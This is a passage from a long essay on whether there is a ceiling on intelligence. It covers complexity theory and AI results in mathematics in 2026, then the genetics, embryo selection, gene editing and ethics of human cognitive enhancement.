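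Even when the author wrote this, it needed an assumption beyond P ≠ NP. If P and NP differ, the time needed for 3-SAT must eventually outgrow every fixed power of n, but it could still be much less than exponential, such as 2^√n. The assumption that ruled this out was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* as the claim that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case.

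In October 2026, AI systems refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, which are the guests in the example. The algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

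P versus NP is still open. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation neither shows that P equals NP nor provides a practical shortcut for every hard problem. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof for a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP.

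The value of better hardware depends heavily on the growth rate. The table shows the largest problem a computer could solve with about a billion steps (2^30) and with about a million times as many (2^50).

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest n with 2^30 steps | Largest n with 2^50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2^n | 30 | 50 |
| 2^√n | 900 | 2,500 |
| n³ | 1,024 | About 104,000 |

The middle row is only an illustration, because the new algorithms save no computation on problems of realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the rules in the dinner example). The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a problem.

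The refutation therefore removes a theoretical reason for thinking that 3-SAT must take exponential time, but it doesn't make any problem easier in practice. It should also make us less confident in claims that a known method is close to the best possible, because most computer scientists had believed the hypothesis and much work on the difficulty of other problems depended on it.

### Whether the brain's algorithms are near the best

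Even if P and NP differ, the brain could still be far from the best possible. Such limits apply to the worst cases, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. People don't solve worst cases either. A host with 50 possible guests, for example, settles for a list that breaks one or two rules. A smarter mind might find a better list by guessing better, without checking more lists.

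A brain that is near the best possible can also leave a lot of room for improvement. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that the human brain may be within a fairly small polynomial factor of optimal, such as n or n². For a problem with a thousand parts, those factors are a thousand and a million. Computer scientists often ignore such factors when they classify problems, but a mind a million times faster, which could do a year's thinking in 32 seconds, would be very different from ours.

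A commenter on the post argues that even the best people are poor at research, and gives an example from AI. A paper in *Nature* in 2000 described a benefit of the ReLU, a simple function used in artificial neural networks. Researchers ignored it for about a decade, rediscovered it between 2009 and 2011, and were using it almost everywhere by 2015. The commenter thinks an AI could make rapid progress just by trying the ideas in neglected papers.

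The post's author replies that human research looks poor compared with what the available information would allow, but perhaps not compared with what any computer could achieve. Finding the simplest explanation for a large set of data is intractable. Any mind has to examine most of its information superficially and guess which parts deserve attention, so even the best possible AI would often miss things that look obvious afterwards.

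This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to reason perfectly, but it doesn't fully explain the ReLU example. The idea was already in print, and testing it took a small experiment, not an intractable search. Researchers missed it largely because nobody can read everything, and machines could read much more without any improvement in their basic algorithms.

The history of AI also shows that algorithms can improve a great deal. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match the image-recognition performance of AlexNet, a leading system in 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three per year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. This is good evidence that early AI algorithms were far from the best possible, but weaker evidence about the brain's algorithms, which have had hundreds of millions of years to improve.

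The post's author agrees that machines would still benefit from more speed, memory and data, and Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers alone could take them far beyond us. The algorithmic argument is therefore more relevant to how quickly machines could improve themselves, and how much hardware they would need, than to whether physical limits allow intelligence far above ours.

### Tasks with a limit on success

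Some tasks have a maximum score that people already reach. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses can avoid losing, so even a superintelligent player could only draw against them. If most tasks were like this, ability would level off not far above ours, however powerful the hardware became.

Prediction levels off more gradually. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy would require initial measurements about a thousand times (2^10) as precise. Another 20 days would require measurements about a million times as precise as the original ones. A more intelligent forecaster could improve the model and choose better instruments, but could not replace missing data.

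Waiting can also limit research. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on living things, economies and other complex systems take time when nobody can simulate those systems accurately enough. Suppose a medical project takes one year of thinking and four years of trials. A researcher who thought infinitely fast would finish in four years instead of five, only 25% faster. Someone clever enough to design a trial that took one year would do much better, so better ideas could help more than faster thinking.

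These examples are a good reason to expect diminishing returns to intelligence in some kinds of work, but they don't show that people are near the limit in most kinds. People can easily misjudge this limit because they compare themselves with other people. Professionals had studied Go for centuries before the computer program AlphaGo beat one of the best of them in 2016, partly with moves that experts had thought were mistakes.

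### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. Computers are universal in a similar sense, because an old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. If human understanding is universal in this way, no smarter mind could understand something that humans never could.

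In the discussion of *How Smart Are Humans?*, a commenter suggests that language may make a mind "cognitively complete", able to represent anything about the world and draw any inference from it. If so, there is no further step like the one from apes to humans. People can also make up for small working memories by writing things down. Someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head can do it on paper, and a mathematician can follow a long proof one page at a time.

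Supporters of universality can add that nobody has found an idea that no human could ever grasp. This is weak evidence, because we might not notice such an idea if we met it. Someone who knew only whole numbers could write larger ones forever and conclude that their notation could express every number, without ever writing a fraction. Likewise, a language can have infinitely many sentences and still be unable to express some ideas.

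Differences between people are a problem for universality. Many people with an IQ of 120 can learn quantum mechanics, but very few with an IQ of 80 ever do. If universality begins at some threshold, we should be able to say roughly where it is, and why a little more ability helps so much below it but only saves time above it. If there is no sharp threshold, understanding comes in degrees, and a smarter mind could understand more than any human.

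A defender of universality can reply that someone with an IQ of 80 could also learn quantum mechanics, given unlimited time, patience and paper. Nobody can test this, because nobody has unlimited time. A person who would need 500 years to understand something will never understand it. So even if universality is true, a mind that is "only faster" can understand things that a slower one never will.

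Universality doesn't follow from the theory of computation either. An ant's brain might be able to compute the same kinds of things as a human brain, yet ants can't learn algebra. The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI could never become far more intelligent than people, because no ordinary computer can create a system that computes more kinds of things than it can itself. Chalmers replied that intelligence doesn't depend on which kinds of things a system can compute. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, but they differ enormously in intelligence.

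### How much a difference in quantity matters

Even if universality is true and smarter minds differ from ours only in speed, memory and numbers, the differences could be very large. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* imagines a genius running at 10,000 times human speed on 10,000 processors at once, and calls the result a god. If the work divided perfectly among the processors, they would do 100 million years of human thinking every year.

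Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Thirty thousand such experts would do 300,000 years of work in that time, which the 10,000 fast copies would finish in about a day. The copies would be less efficient on a real project, because some steps depend on others and copies of one mind may all make the same mistake. But even at a thousandth of that efficiency, they would do the experts' ten years of work in about three years.

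Small improvements in reliability can also make long tasks possible. Suppose a thinker has a 99% chance of getting each step of an argument right and never checks anything. The chance of getting a thousand steps right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 37%. People catch many of their errors by checking, but checking takes time. A thinker who makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore use the same kinds of reasoning as others to finish arguments that they would in practice never finish.

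Universality therefore places people near the physical ceiling only on a measure that ignores time.

### What machines had done by late 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that machines can outperform people at demanding intellectual work. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago leading AI models could not reliably multiply numbers. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By the end of 2026, AI had become superhuman at solving open problems.

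On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% gave full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the AI did not succeed mainly by searching for cases that break a rule. At least three of the problems were important enough that solving one might earn a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

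The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came later that month. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's count for the year, in which 95 of the top 300 open problems had been resolved, 88 by AI or by people working with it and seven by people alone.

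AI has also done well at large practical tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted translation of about 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system.

The record is uneven, however. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce its 372 papers, so it made no publishable progress on more than 90% of them. People had also failed to solve these problems, so the low success rate doesn't put the model below mathematicians. The weaknesses that Genewein and colleagues describe matter more. They say that current models still have trouble learning continually from experience, completing very long tasks and planning robustly. A system can therefore solve problems that the best mathematicians could not and still be worse than an office worker at learning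 a job. Genewein and colleagues also report fairly broad agreement that present methods will not reach the general ability of a typical person without further additions.

These results also bear on universality. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could use the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers to do new things, if and when they understood them. That fits Deutsch's view, because a person may be able to understand a proof that no person could find. But understanding takes time. The website that hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper labels it as understood by humans only in "some parts". A mathematician who could absorb ten pages a day would need more than eight years to read a 30,000-page machine proof. Machines could produce proofs far faster than people could understand them, even if people could understand any one of them.

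### Which ceiling the evidence concerns

If a machine can outperform people at solving open problems, people cannot be at the physical limit of that ability. Chalmers's imagined opponent, who thinks no system could be more intelligent than humans, would now have to make an exception for much of mathematics. The evidence is weaker for abilities in which machines still trail people, but I don't know of any physical reason why there should be more room to improve on humans in mathematics than in planning.

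Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion based on the advantages of digital hardware. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together, and expect hardware or diminishing returns to set the limit. The evidence so far supports this claim, but not the stronger one that a single machine mind could be as far above us as we are above mice.

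The machines' success is weak evidence about how intelligent a biological brain could be, because much of that success may come from advantages no brain could have. An AI system can remember more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime, run many attempts at once and copy whatever works. A brain made of neurons would still have slow signals, noisy channels and a limited energy supply.

The amount of thinking may not fully explain OpenAI's results, though. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took between one and 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. At three-quarters of a word per token and 150 spoken words per minute, this equals about 80 to 1,700 hours of talking. Mathematicians have spent far longer on many open problems. The comparison leaves out the enormous amounts of text and computation used to train the model,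 and much human thought isn't verbal. Still, it suggests that the model's advantage on each problem comes more from its knowledge and way of searching than from the amount of thinking.

If the machines' advantage comes mostly from knowledge, it gives little reason to think better brains are possible, because a brain could not store all that text. If it comes from a better way of searching for ideas, neurons might be able to search that way too, and human brains would then be further below the biological limit than their speed and size suggest. To find out, researchers would have to identify the search method and show that it could work with slow, noisy components. Solving more open problems with larger machines would not be enough to tell.

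## What the answer implies for intelligence enhancement

Machines can surpass people without any change to the human brain. Intelligence enhancement usually means improving a brain that someone already has or will be born with, so how far it can go depends on the method as well as on the upper limit on intelligence.

### Which ceiling limits which method

Better food and schooling, drugs, embryo selection and gene editing all leave people thinking with neurons, so they can't take anyone past the biological ceiling. Better food and schooling help a brain reach the level its genes allow, drugs adjust the chemistry of an existing brain, embryo selection chooses among embryos from the same two parents, and gene editing changes an embryo's DNA. An implant adds electronics to a brain that stays biological. An emulation (a working copy of a brain in software) and an artificial mind have no neurons.

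| Method | What would probably limit it first | Ceiling above that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nutrition and schooling | What a person's genes allow | Biological |
| Drugs | The best chemistry for that particular brain | Biological |
| Embryo selection | How much the parents' embryos differ | Biological |
| Gene editing | Knowing which changes help, and making them safely | Biological |
| Implants | The connection between electronics and neurons | Physical for the implant, biological for the brain |
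| Emulations and artificial minds | Hardware and algorithms | Physical |

The evolutionary ceiling isn't in the table because it doesn't directly limit any of these methods. Parents and doctors can accept drawbacks that natural selection would eliminate, such as a brain that uses more energy or a caesarean birth. The ceiling is still a reason to watch for hidden drawbacks, which is the purpose of the evolutionary optimality challenge. JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, offers iodine and coffee as evidence that simple improvements exist anyway.

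Someone who thinks humans are near the biological ceiling should therefore expect little from the first four methods but could still expect much from artificial minds.

Better living conditions can produce large gains without any genetic change. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) compares the Flynn effect with the rise in height. Europeans grew taller by almost two standard deviations in about a century as diet and hygiene improved, and raw scores on some intelligence tests rose by a similar amount. American adults in 1900 averaged only seven years of schooling. Gains like these shrink once nearly everyone is well fed and well taught, so most proposals for going further involve genes.

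### What differences between people show

The biological limit on intelligence is at least as high as the level the smartest people in history reached. Hsu estimates that the mathematician John von Neumann was about six standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 190, though no test can accurately measure an IQ that high.

Extra ability also seems to keep helping at high levels. Hsu describes a long study of children who scored in the top 1% on tests at about age 13. Those who scored at the one-in-10,000 level were more likely than the rest to earn doctorates, publish research or obtain patents as adults.

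Yudkowsky has argued that all humans occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible minds, with Einstein only slightly above a village idiot. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence that this band is wide compared with the range below it. In one competition for mathematics students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. Every 400 points multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger player by ten, so the champion would be a 100,000-to-1 favourite. Chess programs took about forty years to improve from 1,300 to 2,800.

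Some of these differences come from practice, and much of the evidence comes from board games. A wide range also doesn't show that it would be easy to extend upwards, because people may differ in intelligence mainly because they carry different harmful mutations. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but adding a random part wouldn't necessarily make it better.

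Suppose every child is born with one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and carriers of each mutation leave 1% fewer children. A mutation then lasts about 100 generations, so a typical person carries about 100 of them. The standard deviation between people is about 10, the square root of 100. If every mutation did equal harm whatever else a person carried, someone with none would be ten standard deviations above average.

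That would be an extraordinary person, but the calculation assumes that removing the hundredth fault helps as much as removing the first. Fixing a hundred small faults in an old car puts it in good order, but the last few repairs may make little difference to its speed. Differences between people therefore show that the average could be much higher, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could be far cleverer than the cleverest people so far.

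Some people are much more intelligent than average, which proves that such gains are possible, but the gains are not all genetic. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, a person who scores 190 probably owes about half of the 90 points above average to upbringing and luck. A clone of that person, raised in an ordinary home, would have an expected IQ of about 145.

### Hsu's calculation

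Using only simple statistics, Hsu argues that combining genetic variants people already carry could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann in intelligence as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

Suppose N places in the genome affect intelligence. At each one there is a plus version and a minus version, equally common, and everyone has two copies, one from each parent. Each plus copy adds the same small amount, whatever the other copies are. A person then has 2N copies in total, and the number of plus copies is like the number of heads in 2N coin tosses. It averages N, with a standard deviation of

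√(2N × ½ × ½) = √(N/2)

The best possible genome has 2N plus copies, which is N more than average. Measured in standard deviations, the distance is

N / √(N/2) = √(2N)

Hsu estimates that N is about 10,000, which puts the best genome about 141 genetic standard deviations above the average. A genetic standard deviation is smaller than a standard deviation of IQ, because genes are not the only cause of differences in IQ. If genes account for half of the variance, a genetic standard deviation is √½, or about 0.71, times as large as a standard deviation of IQ. The best genome would then be about 100 standard deviations of IQ above the average, or 1,500 points at 15 points per standard deviation.

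The result is so large because ordinary people have nearly the same number of plus copies. Someone six genetic standard deviations above the average has about 10,424 of the 20,000, or 52%, compared with an average of 50%. The chance that a random person has all 20,000 is about one in 10^6,020, so the fact that nobody like that has ever lived is no evidence about whether such a person is possible.

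The answer also depends on how common the minus versions are. If a fraction q of all copies are minus versions, the average person has 2Nq of them and the distance to a genome with none is

√(2Nq / (1 − q))

| Share of copies that are minus versions | Genetic standard deviations | Standard deviations of IQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 141 | 100 |
| 20% | 71 | 50 |
| 10% | 47 | 33 |
| 1% | 14 | 10 |

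For simplicity, Hsu left this complication out of the estimate of 100 standard deviations, but also found signs that the gene versions that lower intelligence are mostly the rarer ones, with frequencies of about 10% to 20%. Those frequencies would reduce the estimate to between 33 and 50 standard deviations.

The estimate of N is also rough. In a sample of several thousand people, each standard deviation of difference in ability was associated with about 40 extra genetic differences, but the method's random noise was 50 to 100 differences. If N is 1,000 and the versions of each variant are equally common, the best genome would be 32 standard deviations of IQ above average. Every plausible choice of these numbers still puts the best genome far beyond anyone who has lived, so the main question is whether the variants' effects add together.

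### Why the calculation is not a forecast

Near the average, the effects of different genetic variants on intelligence seem to add. If they do, people should resemble each other in intelligence in proportion to the genes they share. Hsu reports an IQ correlation of 0.82 for identical twins raised together and 0.47 for ordinary siblings, who share about half as much of the DNA that varies between people. For unrelated children adopted into the same family, the correlation is 0.05.

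But effects would look additive in an ordinary population even if variants interacted strongly. If two variants each have a frequency of 10%, they occur together only about 1% of the time, so their interaction contributes little to the differences geneticists measure. Hsu uses this point to explain why simple predictions work. For the same reason, ordinary populations provide little evidence about what would happen if someone made thousands of unusual changes in one genome.

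A slight curve can make an enormous difference far from the average. Let x be the gain that simple addition predicts, in standard deviations, and suppose the real gain is

y = 20 × (1 − e^(−x/20))

For a person 3 standard deviations above the average, the formula gives 2.8 instead of 3, a difference of about 3 IQ points. Researchers could easily miss this difference, because few people score that high and tests are least accurate there. But at x = 100 the formula gives 19.9, so the same slight bend would remove four-fifths of the headroom.

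The way testers score IQ tests makes such a bend even harder to see. They rank the raw results and fit the ranks to a bell curve. The sum of thousands of small genetic effects also follows a bell curve. So if real ability levelled off as the sum rose, the conversion would largely remove the bend, and IQ would still look additive.

Giving someone every variant associated with higher intelligence could be harmful. Many of these variants may act on the same few settings of the brain, such as how readily neurons fire or how many connections a growing brain removes. If most people are slightly below the best value of a setting, each variant that raises it will be associated with higher intelligence. Small increases would help, but someone who had all of these variants could be far past the best value.

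Finally, an IQ of 1,600 has no meaning, because IQ ranks people against each other, and among eight billion people we would expect the highest score to be about 195. Hsu's figure is best read as a count of unused genetic variants, expressed in IQ points, which stop measuring ability long before 1,600.

### Maize and chickens

The best evidence that additive effects can keep adding up is that breeders have pushed other species far outside their natural range. Starting in the late nineteenth century, plant breeders selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations. The geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, reported that the high and low strains differed by about 32 of the original maize's standard deviations and that selection was still working. Because the two strains were bred in opposite directions, the high strain is less than 32 standard deviations above the original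 maize.

The blog post *How to Make Superbabies*, by two people who want to edit human embryos, describes a larger change, in modern meat chickens, which are about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. That is equivalent to a human 14 feet tall. Most of the change came from combining genetic variants that wild birds already had, as in Hsu's calculation.

Chickens also illustrate a ceiling. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay almost one a day. This is roughly a thirtyfold increase, but a hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders have very little room left to raise the rate further. Extrapolating from the early gains would have wrongly predicted hens that lay several eggs a day.

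Breeding has harmed meat chickens, which often suffer from lameness and heart failure. *How to Make Superbabies* replies that breeders care about health only when it affects productivity, whereas parents would care about it for its own sake. This is a fair reply, but breeders can also discard the animals that turn out badly in each generation, which removes harmful combinations of genes. Nobody could treat children like that, and a hundred human generations would take more than 2,500 years.

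Oil content and body weight are also simpler than intelligence. A plant can store more oil by doing more of what it already does, whereas better reasoning may need many parts of the brain to change together. So although the breeding experiments are some evidence that people could exceed the present human range, they are poor evidence of how far.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A laboratory can give each one a polygenic score, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain is

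gain = E × r × 15/√2

Here E is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ after removing what family background contributes to the prediction. The √2 is there because only half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families, so siblings vary less than strangers.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique of such services, uses this kind of model. It starts from an estimate that common variants explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families, so r is √0.14, or 0.37.

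| Number of embryos | E | Expected gain in IQ points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 12.9 |

*How to Make Superbabies* gives almost the same figures: 2 points from two embryos, 6 from ten and 10.5 from a hundred. Enthusiasts and critics disagree much less about the size of the gain than about whether it is worth having. The critique calls selection ineffective, noting that a person's score typically changes by 8 points when they retake a test a month later. That comparison is a little unfair, because random errors average out over repeated tests and a real gain of 6 points would not. Neither side expects selection from one couple's embryos to produce anyone outside the normal human range.

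Part of the remaining disagreement is about measurement. Many genetic studies use a test that takes only a few minutes, and the noise in its results makes genetic scores look less accurate than they are. After correcting for this, the developers of one commercial score report a within-family correlation of about 0.45 with general ability. That would raise the expected gain from choosing among ten embryos to 7.3 points, slightly more than the critique treats as the maximum. The developers have kept the details of the score secret, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

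Older estimates show how fast polygenic scores have improved and how much of the gain from selection is lost during IVF. *Embryo selection*, a long online analysis, put the gain achievable in 2016 from ten embryos at about 3 IQ points and the maximum at 9. Its estimate fell to less than 1 point after accounting for the embryos that patients lose at each stage.

Earlier models of screening embryos for disease exaggerated the benefits because they assumed that the chosen embryo would be born. *PEStimate*, a 2026 tool for predicting the results of screening, corrects this error, and the same correction applies to IQ. Suppose each of ten embryos has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and parents try them in order of score until one succeeds. Half the time, the child comes from an embryo ranked second or lower, so the expected gain falls from 6.1 points to about 4.4.

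### Editing embryos

The gains from selection soon level off because even the luckiest embryo has only slightly more plus versions than its siblings. Editing could change as many versions as an engineer knew how to change. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that 500 edits would raise an embryo's expected IQ by about 50 points, compared with 12 points from choosing the best of 500 embryos. In a later discussion, a co-author said that correcting several mistakes had raised the editing estimate to about 85 points.

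These estimates assume that scientists can identify variants that cause higher intelligence. But many variants predict IQ only because they tend to be inherited with nearby variants that raise it, so editing them would have no effect. Other variants might work through the parents, for example by making them more attentive. Editing one of these into a child would help that child's future children rather than the child.

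Critics of the post expect a much smaller gain for these reasons. One guessed that only a third of the variants cause the effects attributed to them, and that even the larger effects are overstated by 20% to 50%. Applying these corrections directly to the 50-point estimate would leave 11 to 14 points. That may be too low, because the original estimate already allowed for some of the problem by using *fine-mapping*, a statistical method for working out which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect.

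The second objection is that the model could fit people with ordinary IQs very well and still be wrong at much higher ones. About 95% of the data behind it come from people with IQs between 70 and 130. An average embryo with 50 extra points would have an expected IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 reaches. With 85 extra points, its expected IQ would be 185, which only about 60 people alive would reach.

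Defenders of the estimate point to Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player whose height is about seven standard deviations above the average. His DNA contains an unusually large number of ordinary height-raising variants, so the effects of these variants seem to keep adding up even far above the average height. The example is useful but limited, because researchers chose to study him for being healthy as well as very tall, whereas many people of extreme height have a pituitary disorder.

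On the available evidence, there seems to be a good case that editing would produce some gain, but a gain of 50 or 85 points depends on assumptions that nobody has tested in people. The post itself recommends staying close to the natural human range in the first generation.

Nobody can make 500 edits yet. According to the post, an engineer could make perhaps five in the day or so before an embryo's first cell division. Its proposed solution is to edit stem cells in stages, check the results each time and then turn a stem cell into an embryo. That depends on a method of making suitable stem cells that scientists first reported in December 2023. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, a representative of a company that sells embryo selection says editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

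### How much the ceiling changes the expected gain

Suppose the biological ceiling is either low, at an IQ of 160, or high, at the 1,600 that Hsu calculated. This ignores, for now, the objection that scores above about 195 have no meaning. An average person could gain at most 60 points if the ceiling is low and 1,500 if it is high. A method that would add T points if there were no ceiling adds either T or that maximum, whichever is smaller.

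If the chance of a low ceiling is 90% and T is 300, the expected gain is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 84 points

The table gives the expected gain for other values.

| Most the method could add (T) | 50% chance of a low ceiling | 90% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 points | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 300 points | 180 | 84 | 62 |
| 1,500 points | 780 | 204 | 74 |

The first two rows correspond roughly to embryo selection and the original estimate for 500 edits. Neither method would raise an average person to even the low ceiling, so the height of the ceiling doesn't affect the result. A decision about whether to support research on these methods should therefore depend mainly on how well they work, rather than on whether humans are near the highest possible intelligence.

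In the last row, the average gain depends mostly on the less likely but much larger outcome. A low ceiling has a 90% chance and would limit the gain to 60 points, but the average is 204 points, and 150 of those come from the 10% chance of a high ceiling. If the high ceiling were at an IQ of 400 instead of 1,600, the average would fall to 84. If it stayed at 1,600 but the chance of a low ceiling were 5%, as in the example used in counting possible species, the average would be 1,428.

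An average that varies this much is a poor basis for a decision. Each extra point may also be worth less than the last, or more if a few exceptional minds make most discoveries. Giving the two outcomes and their probabilities is more informative than giving the average.

A ceiling would limit gains sooner for people who are already exceptional. Someone with an IQ of 150 has only 10 points of headroom if the ceiling is low. With a 50% chance of a low ceiling, a method that could otherwise add 50 points would add 30 on average, and with a 90% chance it would add 14. *How to Make Superbabies* says that the gain from editing hardly depends on the starting IQ, because even very clever people carry thousands of variants that lower it. That follows only if there is no ceiling near the top of the present range. If editing raised IQ much less in embryos with high polygenic scores than in average ones,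 that would be some of the best evidence we could get of a low biological ceiling.

### Whether higher intelligence would be better

Many people think it would be bad to raise human intelligence even if doctors could do it safely. They worry that cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons, or that only the rich would benefit. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that some of this opposition comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things are.

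Researchers surveyed electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others, and offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one. The groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that most people happened to have the service that suited them best.

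Bostrom and Ord apply the same suspicion to intelligence with their reversal test. They ask people who think an increase would be bad whether a decrease would be good. Most say no, so they have to believe that the present level is better than any slightly higher or lower one. Few of the many possible levels can be better than those near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord conclude that opponents of enhancement need to explain why the present level is special.

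This resembles Chalmers's argument that it would be surprising if humans had just reached an upper bound on intelligence, and it has a similar weakness, because the present level isn't a random point on the scale. People have designed schools, jobs and laws for minds like their own, so a change in either direction could be disruptive. Natural selection may also have favoured roughly the present level, although the level that is best for reproduction need not be best for people.

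A second version of the test deals with disruption. Suppose a pollutant that nobody can remove is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors develop a genetic treatment that raises it by the same amount, so intelligence stays at its present level. Years later the pollutant disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer. If increases are bad, people should put the pollutant back. Few would want to, which suggests that most people don't think the present level is best. Those who would still refuse a direct increase have to explain the difference, perhaps by citing the risks of the treatment.

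People could gain from enhancement even if everyone became cleverer, because a new cure works just as well when everyone else is clever too. Another objection to enhancement is that being clever is useful only if others are less clever. This is true of competition for places at a famous university, but if it were true in general, lowering everyone's intelligence equally would do no harm, and most people believe it would be bad.

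Philosophers disagree about how useful the test is. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Monro (2021), in *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, accepts the challenge and argues against genetic enhancement. The test seems most effective against the claim that more intelligence would be bad in itself. It has little force against objections to a particular method, because Bostrom and Ord assume that the method is medically safe.

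### What headroom does not establish

Even if the biological ceiling is very high, reaching it could be extremely hard. Hsu estimated that identifying the 10,000 or so variants would take DNA and test scores from about a million people. The resulting list wouldn't explain how the changes would work together in a brain unlike any that has existed. Engineers can use ordinary variation to imitate the cleverest people, but they have no examples of anyone smarter.

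The possibility of greater intelligence also doesn't make any method of enhancement safe. A strange result from family studies bears on both embryo selection and editing. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that, in one large British sample, the effects of variants on a child's own cognitive ability had a correlation of −0.59 with their apparent effects through the parents. Taken literally, this means that variants that make a child cleverer would tend to make that child's own children less clever. The paper suggests that the estimates are more likely to be wrong, which is also a reason for caution because clinics use similar data to rank embryos.

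Clinical evidence for polygenic embryo screening is thin even when the aim is to avoid disease, which is less controversial than enhancement. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared selecting embryos by their genetic score for breast cancer with the usual visual grading. The two methods' choices typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that difference would affect a child's health. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that professional societies have warned that the technique is not ready for clinics. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be to be used for choosing embryos, and companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind their services.

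Whether a gain is desirable depends partly on what parents expect from it. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that parents who choose an "intelligent" embryo may treat the child as a product and be disappointed. Two children of the same parents differ in IQ by about 12 points on average, so a child whose parents paid for an expected gain of 6 points could easily score lower than an unselected sibling.
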